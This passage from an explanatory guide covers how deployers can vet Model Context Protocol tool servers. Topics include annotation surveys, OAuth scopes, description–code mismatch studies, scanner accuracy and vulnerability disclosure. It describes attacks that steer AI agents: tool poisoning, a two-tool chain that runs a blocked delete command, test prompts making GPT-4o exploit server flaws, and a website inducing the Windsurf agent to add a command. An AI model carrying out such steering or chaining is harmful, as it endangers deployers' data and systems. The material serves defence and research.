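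By late November 2026, Model Context Protocol had not listed any of the seven proposals as accepted or final. The discussion group can only make recommendations, and its charter still listed as open questions whether to standardise more annotations and whether to allow them on results. Under the protocol's rules, a working group or the core maintainers must sponsor a proposal before formal review. A discussion group cannot sponsor one, but it can start a working group that does. A sponsored proposal then needs a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the core maintainers. A proposal that nobody has sponsored after 180 days becomes dormant but is not rejected. A deployer choosing servers now should plan on having only the four existing annotations.

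### How many tools have annotations

Trofimov and Novikov made the largest count. They took a copy of the official registry on 27 July 2026, found 9,234 servers with a remote address, and requested each server's tool list without logging in or calling any tools. Just over half of the servers, 4,838, returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. Of the 98,291 tools returned, 74.0% had at least one annotation and 61.7% had all four.

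A single publisher raises those figures considerably. The GitHub account `pipeworx-io` ran 1,274 of the responding servers and supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and each of those tools had all four fields set. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation, 30.3% had all four, and 47.2% had none.

The same publisher, `pipeworx-io`, also skews the figures on what the annotations contain. The most common combination describes a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open to the outside world. It covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when `pipeworx-io` is excluded. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. Most other publishers seem to distinguish between their tools to some extent. Of the servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% used more than one combination, although on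 a typical server one combination covered about four fifths of the tools.

For the question a deployer is likely to ask first, whether a tool can destroy something, the tool lists gave these answers.

| Declaration | Share of all tools |
|---|---|
| Read-only, with a `destructiveHint` that therefore does not apply | 52.8% |
| Not read-only, and possibly destructive | 3.1% |
| Not read-only, but only adds things | 9.8% |
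| Some annotations, but no `destructiveHint` | About 8% |
| No annotations | 26.0% |

Only 12.9% of the tools (the second and third rows together) have a destructive classification that applies. More than half of the tools claim to be read-only, and a read-only tool doesn't need one, so the low share is less of a problem than it seems. Without `pipeworx-io` the share is similar, at 11.7%, but the main reason it is low is different. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% have no annotations, and only 26.0% combine a read-only claim with an irrelevant `destructiveHint`. With or without `pipeworx-io`, about three quarters of the classifications that apply are claims that the tool only adds things, and relying on such a claim requires trust in the publisher.

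Afsar found fewer annotations on local servers. Of the 400 servers he drew at random, 195 started, and these offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that had any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had them on none. He warns against concluding that partly annotated servers don't exist, since a sample of this size could miss them if they made up 1.5% of the population, and an earlier run of his study found four.

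One study found 26.0% without annotations and the other found 58.8%. About two thirds of that gap comes from one publisher, `pipeworx-io`, and leaving it out raises the first figure to 47.2%. The studies also cover different servers. Trofimov and Novikov counted remote servers that answered an anonymous request, while Afsar sampled local npm packages that started without credentials, so neither study covers servers that reveal their tools only after login.

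Chance could explain much of what remains. Afsar's servers annotated either all their tools or none, so his result depends on 194 publishing decisions rather than 2,766. One server had 300 tools, and dropping it would move his figure to about 54% if those tools had no annotations, or about 66% if they did. The sampling dates were less than four weeks apart, which probably matters little.

Annotations are more common in hand-picked samples. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of the tools had no annotations. A deployer that mostly uses well-known servers may therefore find more annotations than these surveys suggest. One that picks a local server from the registry, as Norvane did, will probably find none.

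### Access scopes, which a service can enforce

Annotations describe individual tools, while an access scope is a permission on an account. A server that uses someone else's account must request these permissions, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without receiving its password.

When Norvane's office manager connects Quillmail to the shared mailbox, the server sends her browser to the mail provider's login page with a list of the scopes it is requesting. The provider shows her the list and, if she agrees, issues Quillmail a token, a string of characters tied to those scopes, which Quillmail attaches to each request. Suppose the provider offers separate scopes for reading mail, sending mail and full control. If the token covers only reading, the provider will refuse any request to send or delete mail, regardless of Quillmail's annotations or code.

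Publishers have reason to request only the scopes their tools need, because requesting too few breaks the tools and the deployer can see any extra ones on the consent screen. A technician can compare the requested scopes with the tools the server offers. If a server offers only search and reading but requests full control, the publisher may have taken the easiest option or may have plans that the tool list omits. Either possibility is worth asking about before anyone clicks "agree".

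Scopes apply to the whole server, so if Quillmail may read and send, the code behind `read_message` can send too. They don't control what happens to data once the server has read it, so a server with permission to read can copy an entire mailbox to the publisher's machines. They also don't control what a local server does with the files on the laptop. A deployer can choose only from the scopes the service offers, and some services offer none. A server that logs in with the mailbox password can do whatever the password allows.

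Who runs the service also matters. Norvane's mail provider can act as an independent check because it has no connection to Quillmail's publisher. When a software company publishes a tool server for its own product, it both requests and enforces the scopes, so they don't restrain the company. They still restrain the agent, which is useful if an outsider's email misleads it.

MCP also lets a remote server require an additional scope when a call needs one, so a deployer can start with narrow access and widen it later. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), the protocol supported this in February but gave no guidance on defining or managing scopes for individual tools, so each server's developer had to work that out. A deployer can't assume that two mail servers with similar tools will divide their permissions the same way.

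The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. A reviewer with a restricted test account may therefore approve a list of two tools when the office's real account would receive four. The reviewer should request the list again with the same scopes that the agent will have. For the same reason, the anonymous requests in Trofimov and Novikov's census may have missed tools that some servers show only to logged-in callers.

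Norvane's technician repeats the request with the permissions Quillmail requests and gets the same four tools. But the login page requests full control of the mailbox, with no option to grant less. Deleting messages requires that scope, but the office manager never asked for an agent that deletes anything. The technician writes to `quillmail-dev` to ask whether the server will run with read-only permission.

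## Checking the declarations against the code

Norvane's technician has Quillmail's package, so the technician can open the function behind `read_message` and check whether it only reads. Researchers have compared descriptions with code for thousands of tools, and their results show how often the descriptions are wrong. A deployer can also run a scanner, software that inspects a tool server and reports suspected risks. Scanners save a lot of reading, but they raise many false alarms and miss many real faults.

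### When a description and its code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool as a pair (D, C). D is the tool description that the model sees, and C is the code. They write Φ for what the tool does for its caller and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings. Each has a claimed version, taken from D, and an actual version, taken from C. A tool has a description–code inconsistency if

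Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

where ⊈ means "is not contained in". The condition on functions is strict in both directions, so a tool fails if it does more than its description says and also if it does less. The condition on effects is looser. Every actual effect must appear among the declared ones, but a warning about a file write that never happens does not count as an undeclared effect.

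A tool that breaks the first condition has mismatched functionality, and one that breaks the second has undeclared side effects. Shi and colleagues illustrate the subtypes with variations on a file-search tool.

| Type | Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well |
| | Overclaimed | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
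| | Misclaimed | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| | Ambiguous | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared side effects | Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| | State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
| | Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

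A tool can have both types. For example, code that quietly searches cloud storage also sends the file name there. The study counts each such tool under its main subtype.

The definition does not require bad intent. A developer may add a feature and forget to update the text, or describe a feature and never finish it. The definition also leaves out annotations, so the study's counts do not show how many tools falsely claim to be read-only.

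### How the checker works

Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that works on Python servers. It finds where the code registers each tool, then extracts the tool's description and the function that runs when the model calls the tool. To these it adds the project's own helper functions, following calls down three levels, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests, file deletions and reads of stored credentials.

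The program prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with the description and the collected code, once to check whether they are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent. If both answers have the same label, including the subtype, the program accepts it. Otherwise, it prompts the model a third time with the reasons from both answers and has it decide.

The second question matters because a model's answer depends on how a question is framed. The researchers tested each prompt alone and then the full method on 400 hand-labelled pairs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent pairs that the method flagged.

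| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only whether the pair is consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Ask only whether it is inconsistent | 78.80% | 100% |
| Ask both, and arbitrate if the answers differ | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The recall of 97.46% overstates how well DCIChecker would do in ordinary use, because half of the 400 pairs the researchers chose were ones it had flagged, whereas it flagged only about one in nine in the full collection. Among the 200 pairs it had cleared, the reviewers found five real mismatches, or 2.5%. If that rate holds for all 15,123 cleared pairs, the program missed about 380 mismatches and correctly found about 1,830, for a recall of about 83%. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only five cases.

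### How many tools and servers have mismatches

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, or 9.93%. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description to compare. Among the 17,030 that had one, the share flagged was 11.20%, or about 13% after adjusting for the checker's estimated errors.

Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of the cases, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. Overclaiming was the largest subtype, at 35.40% of all cases. A tool that can't do what its description says will often just waste a call. Undeclared side effects are usually more worrying for a deployer, and they affected about 470 tools, or 2.5% of the total.

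Some overclaims are dangerous too. Shi and colleagues found a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange that, according to its description, would prompt the user for approval first, but the code placed the order without asking. A deployer who relied on that description and switched off its own approval step would have had no approval step at all. Another tool was described as converting a "local PDF file", but it uploaded the file to an outside service.

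*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers and found more basic errors. In 3,449 servers (32%), the description of at least one parameter gave the wrong meaning. Where several servers did the same job, the one whose description met the study's quality standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against a baseline of 20%. This gives publishers a reason to write fuller descriptions but less reason to write accurate ones, because the model chooses a tool without access to the code.

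A deployer connects whole servers, so it also needs to know how many servers have at least one mismatch. If each tool had a 9.93% chance of a mismatch, independently of the others, the chance for a server with ten tools would be

1 − (1 − 0.0993)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65%. The servers in the study had 8.7 tools on average, and the same formula gives 60% for a server of that size. The actual share was 35.00%, or 775 of 2,214 servers.

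Part of the gap arises because servers vary in size, and a server with one or two tools has few chances to have a mismatch. The rest arises because mismatches cluster in certain servers. The study's totals imply that 427 of the affected servers had one mismatch, 165 had two and 183 had three or more. Those 183 were 8.27% of all the servers studied but had 60.30% of the mismatches, though some probably just had more tools.

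Mismatches on the same server also tend to be alike. On servers with more than one mismatch, 66.01% of the mismatched tools had that server's most common subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server often share a template and a developer's writing habits, so the same mistake gets repeated. In this study, 45% of the servers with any mismatch had more than one. A technician who finds one wrong description should therefore check the server's other descriptions.

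### What scanners inspect

DCIChecker is a research program that checks only whether declarations match the code. Most scanners look for a wider range of risks, including vulnerabilities and tool poisoning (hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description). These scanners differ mainly in what they examine.

| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading texts | Tool descriptions and the host's configuration | Anything that appears only in the code |
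| Matching patterns in code | Source files, for risky expressions | Whether outside input can reach the expression |
| Having a model read the code | Source files and configuration | Subtly misleading text, and results can vary between runs |
| Running the server in isolation | Files opened, programs started, network connections | Behaviour that the test calls do not trigger |
| Probing from outside | Replies to test calls | Faults that the test calls do not reach |

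According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), the scanner mcp-scan belongs in the first row because it inspects host configurations and tool descriptions. Cisco's scanner assessed descriptions in one of the tests below and analysed source code in another. The description "scanned with Cisco's tool" is therefore incomplete without specifying what was scanned.

Scanning can also be risky. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that mcp-scan has to launch a server to get its descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A technician should scan an unknown local server on an isolated machine.

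### How many alerts are real

In the largest test of scanners, *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers and got more than 37,288 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but often disagreed with one another. The researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct.

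The 96.89% is a share of servers, while "fewer than half" is a share of alerts, so multiplying the two does not give the share of servers with real problems. That share also depends on how the real alerts are spread across servers, which neither figure measures. Suppose every server had four alerts and half of all alerts were real. If the real alerts were spread at random, about 94% of servers would have at least one. If each affected server had four real alerts, only 50% of servers would have any.

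Kraishan measured alerts and servers separately, using a scanner that matches patterns in code. A single reviewer checked 42 alerts in each of seven classes. Overall, 56% were correct, but accuracy varied widely by class. For dependencies without a fixed version, 93% of alerts were correct, because the fault is visible in one line of a file. For command injection, where an outsider's text ends up running as a command, 17% were correct, because the scanner can detect that a program runs commands but not whether an outsider's text reaches them.

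Kraishan lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.14% to about 7.6% after correcting each class for its own error rate. The calculation leaves out servers whose code was unavailable instead of counting them as clean. It also does not account for faults the scanner missed, and the reviewer found two real problems in 120 files without alerts.

Other false alarms occur when a scanner flags a tool's intended behaviour. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt reviewed 27 pattern-matching alerts on ten servers and judged six to be genuine. Nine of the 27 concerned a browser tool that is meant to take screenshots and run scripts. Ordinary usage notes such as "You MUST call this function first" triggered another eight, which warned of hidden instructions to the model.

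Language models also make many false reports. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories for vulnerabilities, then had an AI agent recheck 2,287 of the candidates. The agent kept 438. Researchers at Trend Micro checked those by hand and confirmed 93, which is 21% of what the agent kept and about 4% of the candidates it rechecked.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran five detectors, including their own SCAN-MCP, on the same 100 servers. They counted a report as confirmed only if an analyst could reproduce the harmful effect on an isolated machine.

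| Detector | Method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Patterns in code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model reads code | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's scanner | Compares code with description | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Model reads code | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Model proposes, fixed rules filter | 150 | 124 | 83% |

This standard is strict, so some unconfirmed reports may describe real faults. Confirming a few of them required a login or a storage service that the analysts did not have. Even SCAN-MCP, the most precise detector, missed 43 confirmed single-tool faults that AI-Infra-Guard found.

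SCAN-MCP also looks for faults that appear only when two or more tools are used together, which checking each description against its own code would miss. In one example from Zha and colleagues, a server has a tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can get the agent to write the forbidden command into a file with the first tool and run that file with the second, even though both tools do what their descriptions say. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such chains on the 100 servers, and the analysts confirmed 19 of them, spread over nine servers. When they tried the last tool in each chain on its own, none of the 19 attacks worked.

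### Tests on servers with known faults

Checking alerts by hand shows how many are false, but little about what a scanner missed. To measure that, researchers need servers whose faults they already know. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports a test on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 without. The vulnerabilities let text from the caller reach a dangerous operation unchecked.

| Scanner | Flagged, of 130 vulnerable servers | Flagged, of 130 benign servers |
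|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 (36%) | 56 (43%) |
| Cisco's scanner | 35 (27%) | 32 (25%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92%) | 0 |

Alarms from the first two scanners were almost useless for identifying these faults. Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable and benign servers at nearly the same rate, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged benign servers more often than vulnerable ones. According to the study, Cisco's scanner judged tools by their descriptions, so it flagged powerful tools and could not detect faults in the code. MCPSafetyScanner did not use the code to guide its test calls, which often failed to reach the faulty part.

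VIPER-MCP traces how input reaches a dangerous operation in the code, then attacks the running server to confirm the fault. This took about 15 minutes per server. The test used the kind of fault VIPER-MCP was built to find, so the 92% result may not hold for other kinds. It missed ten vulnerable servers, whose faults were of types it does not yet cover.

Deliberately malicious servers are harder for some scanners to catch. *When MCP Servers Attack* generated 120 of them, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. In 2025, mcp-scan caught four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a model to read the code, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four with poisoned descriptions. Each of its scans cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. Both scanners may have improved since, but a tool that reads only descriptions cannot find an attack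 in the code.

A score of zero can also mean that a scanner could not read the program. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested their own scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code check gave all seven JavaScript servers 0.0 because it could analyse only Python. When they ran the servers in isolation and monitored them, the scanner flagged all nine.

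That result is weaker than it sounds. Five of the JavaScript servers all scored 60.7, although their planted faults ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The monitor was probably reacting to something the five had in common, such as how they start. The test also included no harmless servers, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

### How to read a score

Many directories reduce all this to a grade. Schipper runs one such service, MCP Observatory, which covered 74,101 servers on 6 September 2026 (*MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, 2026). It put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band, while the scanners that Chen and colleagues tested rated nearly all servers as risky. The two figures cover different collections of servers, but most of the gap probably comes from the scanners' different definitions of risk.

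Schipper labels each piece of evidence by its source. He calls it attested if anyone can verify the record behind it, reported if it rests only on a third party's word, and inferred if a program guessed it from a pattern. A further label, "insufficient evidence", replaces a grade of A or B when the service has not analysed the source code. He argues that other dashboards show unanalysed servers in the same green as servers whose code somebody examined and found clean.

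| State of the evidence | Example | Servers in Schipper's collection | What a deployer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | A build attestation | 2,122 | That particular fact is true |
| Relayed | An entry in the official registry | 18,946 | The registry lists the server |
| Guessed | A safety finding from a pattern | 17,852 | Somebody should look at the code |
| Never examined | A grade withheld for lack of source | 1,944 | Nothing about the code |

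A server can appear in several rows. The guesses are by far the most numerous. Of the 45,525 safety findings Schipper counted, 24,373 were a single code pattern of the lowest severity. An absence of findings can be just as uninformative. His service raised no permission warning for 82% of the 33,222 servers whose tool lists it had, which he takes to mean only that a keyword search found no matches.

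A deployer reading a grade should therefore look for the individual findings, sort them into these four states, and check which version the service examined. When Schipper took his snapshot, 20,417 grades were stale. If a directory shows only a letter grade, with no findings, version or date, the deployer cannot tell whether the service found no problems or never read the server.

Running a second scanner helps less than one might expect, because scanners look for different things. The best figures are for agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) rather than tool servers. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 81.9% of the skills with any alert were flagged by only one of three scanners. One scanner raised most of the alerts on skills that the catalogue judged suspicious, while another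 caught most of the skills that the catalogue judged malicious. When two scanners disagree, each may be right about the part it examined. A majority vote would discard most of the real findings along with the false ones.

### What a deployer can check on a remote server

Without the code, a deployer can only compare a tool's description with the behaviour it observes. It can create a test account, fill it with invented data, call each tool and look at the result. This will catch a tool that does a different job from the one described, and often one that does less. The deployer can spot an ambiguous description by reading the text alone. It can also look for undeclared changes in the account, for example by comparing a mailbox before and after a call. If the mail provider keeps an access log, the log is better evidence than the server's reply, because the server's publisher does not write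 the log.

None of these checks would reveal a server that keeps copies of the messages. A deployer can look for copying by planting a unique web address in a test message and watching for visits. A visit would show that somebody or something had followed the link, but a lack of visits wouldn't rule out copying, since whoever holds the copy may never follow the link.

Looking for vulnerabilities from outside is even harder. Without guidance from the code, MCPSafetyScanner missed 64% of the vulnerable servers in the test above. Sending attack inputs to someone else's machine without permission may also be illegal, so a deployer should get the publisher's agreement first or send only ordinary calls.

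If the publisher has released source code, scanning it gives only indirect evidence about the remote version. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists several reasons a live server may differ from its published form, including a different version, extra software wrapped around it and the operator's own settings. A server could also behave well during a test and differently afterwards. For a remote server that handles sensitive data, the deployer will have to rely mostly on limiting what the server receives and on the publisher's written commitments.

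Norvane's technician starts with the local package and a test mailbox. The code for `read_message` marks each message as read, although the tool is described only as reading messages and is annotated as changing nothing. This undeclared state mutation is probably innocent, but it would clear the unread markers that the letting agents rely on. The other three tools behave as described.

A scanner then raises three alerts on the package. Two flag `delete_message` for deleting messages and `send_message` for sending them, as their names suggest. The third flags a line that reads a stored credential, which is the token Quillmail needs to log in to the mailbox. A directory also gives Quillmail an A, on a page that covers both versions. The small print on the page shows that the directory scanned the GitHub repository at version 1.3.0, so the grade covers neither the package Norvane has pinned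 nor the program behind the remote address.

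## Finding out about known vulnerabilities and incidents

None of the three scanner alerts on Quillmail pointed to a real fault, but someone else may have examined the server more closely and found one. People who find a vulnerability usually report it to the publisher, who fixes it and issues an advisory, a published notice of the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Anyone can search these advisories for free, but a search only helps if the finder reported the flaw and the publisher issued an advisory.

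### From the finder to the deployer

Markdownify is a tool server that converts web pages and other documents to Markdown, a plain-text format. Its `webpage-to-markdown` tool originally checked only that the caller had supplied an address. An attacker who could steer the agent could therefore make the server fetch pages from inside the private network where it ran. This flaw, CVE-2025-5276, is the main example in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

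Someone who finds a vulnerability should first report it privately, because a public report also informs attackers. On GitHub, they can send the maintainers a private draft advisory if the maintainers have turned on private reporting. The Model Context Protocol project has turned it on for its specification and official development kits, and asks people not to report vulnerabilities through public channels. Both sides then usually keep the details secret while the maintainers write a fix. This embargo is often limited to 90 days, after which the finder may publish even if no fix exists.

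Each GitHub advisory has an identifier beginning with GHSA, and GitHub can also assign it a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw one number so that different databases and tools can refer to it by the same number. Each advisory names the package and the range of affected versions, and the deployer's software can compare that range with the exact version in its inventory.

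| Step | What should happen | How the deployer can miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder contacts the maintainer privately | The publisher gives no contact or does not accept reports |
| Embargo | The maintainer writes a fix in secret | The deployer keeps using the faulty version without knowing |
| Publication | An advisory appears with a CVE number | The flaw appears only in an ordinary GitHub issue |
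| Repair | The publisher releases a fixed version | The fix is incomplete or never comes |
| Matching | The deployer compares advisories with its inventory | The inventory lacks the server or its exact version |

Some publishers do not accept vulnerability reports. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its repository of example servers excludes the servers from vulnerability reporting because they are meant for teaching, not production. An organisation that runs one in production should not expect an advisory about it.

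In response to the Markdownify report, the maintainer restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and had inherited known bypasses from another project. A deployer who installed the new version and assumed the problem was fixed could still have been exposed.

### An audit of 414 live servers

In July 2026 the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla looked for tool servers that anyone could reach over the internet. *Exposed by Design* reports that he confirmed 640 and tested 414 of them with a program that sends attack inputs and examines the replies. After reviewing the stronger alerts by hand, he counted 68 reportable vulnerabilities and filed an advisory for each, with a 90-day embargo. At the time of writing, 19 were public and the other 49 were still under embargo.

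A deployer who searched the public advisories at that point would have found 28% of the flaws Padilla had reported. A server with no public advisory could therefore still have an unpublished report against it. For flaws reported in July, the 90 days ended in October, when Padilla planned to publish another batch.

In one public case, a document-processing server called epwforge had a tool that fetched any address it received. Padilla pointed the tool at an internal address from which cloud machines can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. He inferred from the delay that the server could reach the internal service, and did not retrieve any credentials to prove it. The publisher then limited the tool to a list of approved domains.

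The figure of 68 counts vulnerabilities rather than servers, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the 414 servers had one. Padilla's program also raised many more alerts than he filed, including possible tool poisoning on 47 servers and possible command injection on 38. One person decided which alerts were real, and he had not yet measured how many flaws the program misses.

Most of the maintainers Padilla dealt with were individual developers, and many had no security contact. He opened an issue in any repository that did not accept private reports. Some maintainers fixed the flaw within a day, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running on a public address.

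Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed in his 21 July scan, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers when he scanned again on 24 July. Some may have come back later, since developers' laptops and free hosting services often go offline temporarily. Only nine (22%) of the 41 servers he had rated critical had disappeared. He warns against treating a vanished server as repaired, because the same faulty code can reappear at a new address with no link to the old advisory.

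### How maintainers handled 53 vulnerabilities

Shi and colleagues followed reports over a longer period and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers, using records up to February 2026. Their study is separate from the one that compared tool descriptions with code. Of the 53 vulnerabilities, 35 came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists flaws by CVE number. The other 18 were in neither that database nor the GitHub advisories the researchers collected. The researchers found these only by reading ordinary issues in the repositories of 100 popular servers.

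About a third of the known flaws were therefore missing from the places that a deployer's software would normally check. That share depends on where the researchers searched, and it might change if they also read the issues of less popular projects. In any case, a deployer should search a server's GitHub issues for words such as "security" and "vulnerability" as well as checking the databases.

| Maintainer's reaction | Vulnerabilities |
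|---|---|
| Repaired it with high priority | 33 (62.3%) |
| Repaired it with low priority | 8 (15.1%) |
| Replied but did not repair it | 9 (17.0%) |
| Did not respond | 3 (5.7%) |

Repairs took 37.3 days on average, counted from the first public report to the change in the source code. Deployers wait longer, because the publisher still has to release a new package and they have to install it. The 12 unrepaired flaws had been public for 92.3 days on average when the study ended. A few very slow cases may account for much of both averages.

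Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code across three files, so few deployers could write one themselves while they waited. In 43 of the 53 cases, text from the caller reached a sensitive operation without a proper check, as in Markdownify, and 27 of these let an attacker run commands.

The tool descriptions gave little warning of such dangers. Shi and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,856 tools on the 100 popular servers (not on the 45 vulnerable ones). About 65% gave only the tool's basic function. Security restrictions or advice on preventing misuse appeared in 7.0% of the tool descriptions and 1.8% of the parameter descriptions. A publisher cannot describe a flaw it doesn't know about, but it could state that a tool must not fetch internal addresses. Markdownify's description, "Convert a webpage to markdown", included no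 such restriction.

Only 17.5% of these tools had annotations, far below the share Afsar found on well-known servers, so a deployer cannot assume that popular servers are better annotated.

The researchers also tested whether warnings could protect a deployer before a fix is available. They wrote 792 prompts that tried to make an agent exploit the flaws and ran them on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

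| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 56.61% |
| A warning about the wrong kind of flaw | 9.89% |
| A warning about the likely flaw | 6.69% |
| The model reconsiders each call before making it | 2.19% |
| A warning about the likely flaw, and reconsideration | 0.04% |

An incorrect warning worked nearly as well as a correct one, so most of the benefit probably came from making the model more cautious. The scores counted only successful attacks, so an agent that refused every call would have scored zero, the best possible result. A deployer could use this method as a stopgap, but should check that the agent still does its ordinary work.

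### Why remote servers fit this system badly

An advisory is written for users who have installed a particular version and can replace it. The operator of a remote server chooses the version, and the deployer cannot confirm which one is running. The deployer therefore cannot tell from an advisory for "versions before 1.5" whether it was ever affected.

One advantage of remote servers is that when the operator fixes a fault, every customer gets the fix at once, including those who never read advisories. But the operator can make the fix without telling anyone, and since nobody else has a copy of the faulty code, outsiders may never learn that the fault existed. Because these fixes are undisclosed, there is no public count of them.

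Disclosure matters most when the flaw may already have exposed data. A letting agency whose mail passed through a faulty server needs to know when the server was vulnerable and whether anyone exploited the flaw, because it may have to warn its tenants. A range of affected version numbers does not provide this information. Only the operator has the logs, so the deployer depends on the operator to examine them and report what it finds. Contracts and laws can require the operator to do this in some cases.

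Sometimes there is no operator left to ask. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX Security, which sells software security products, examined 5,095 hostnames from three registries and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere. Some of the domains were for sale, so a stranger could buy one and take over the address, as with the abandoned GitHub usernames.

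### The dispute over starting local servers

Deployers can also miss a risk because the supplier does not consider it a vulnerability. In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed over how the official MCP development kits start a local server. The kit runs a command from the host's configuration, such as one to run a Python program, without first checking that the command starts a tool server. If the command does something else, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

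This is harmless if the deployer writes the configuration, but if an application builds it from text supplied by outsiders, those outsiders can run any command they like. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms. The 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate, far larger than the number of systems they tested.

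Anthropic replied that the behaviour is "expected", which VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says is the only word the company put on the record. According to OX, Anthropic's fuller position is that the start-up method is a secure default and that application developers must check their inputs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later changed its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". Other suppliers gave similar replies. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the makers of FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building servers, as replying that the protocol starts a process "by design".

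The Model Context Protocol's reporting policy explains the reasoning more fully, although it isn't a reply to OX. It points out that a malicious local server can run any code as soon as somebody starts it. The kit's local connection "is not a sandbox", so organisations that want to isolate a server have to do it themselves.

The two sides agree on what the code does but disagree about who should check the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that developers either define the permitted commands in advance or set an option acknowledging that the kit may run unsafe ones. A change in the kits would reach every application built on them, whereas today each developer has to think of the danger and write code to check the command.

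Such checks can fail. Flowise, a platform for building agents, allowed only certain programs, and OX got past its filter in one step by using a feature of a permitted program. OX sees this as evidence against leaving the problem to individual developers. It is also evidence against any central filter that checks only the program's name, though a list of complete commands would be harder to evade. Neither kind of filter would stop a malicious server that the deployer had chosen to install, so Anthropic is right that the kits cannot make local servers safe. But OX's proposed option would require only one line of code from developers and would make the danger visible, and calling the behaviour "expected" is not a reason to reject that option.

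Because Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability, the CVE numbers in OX's list belong to products built on the kits, so a deployer has to look up each product it uses. Of the ten entries, OX marks three as patched, six as reported and one with a warning. It also lists CVE-2026-33224 for two products, Bisheng (patched) and Jaaz (not patched), so a deployer who searches by number alone could conclude that Jaaz is safe. OX notified LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, on 11 January, but its maintainers did not acknowledge the report directly until 18 March.

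Under OX's position, a deployer should treat affected products as vulnerable now, keep them off the public internet, stop outside text from reaching the configuration, run them in a sandbox (a restricted environment), and disable any exposed feature until a patch arrives. Under Anthropic's, a deployer should not wait for a change in the kits, and should treat adding a local server as running a stranger's program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts with one-click installation to show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It also recommends a sandbox.

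A deployer can therefore isolate its local servers without deciding who is right. It should also prevent the agent from editing the configuration. OX showed that text from a malicious website could lead the agent in Windsurf, a programming application, to add a new command, which then ran without further action by the user.

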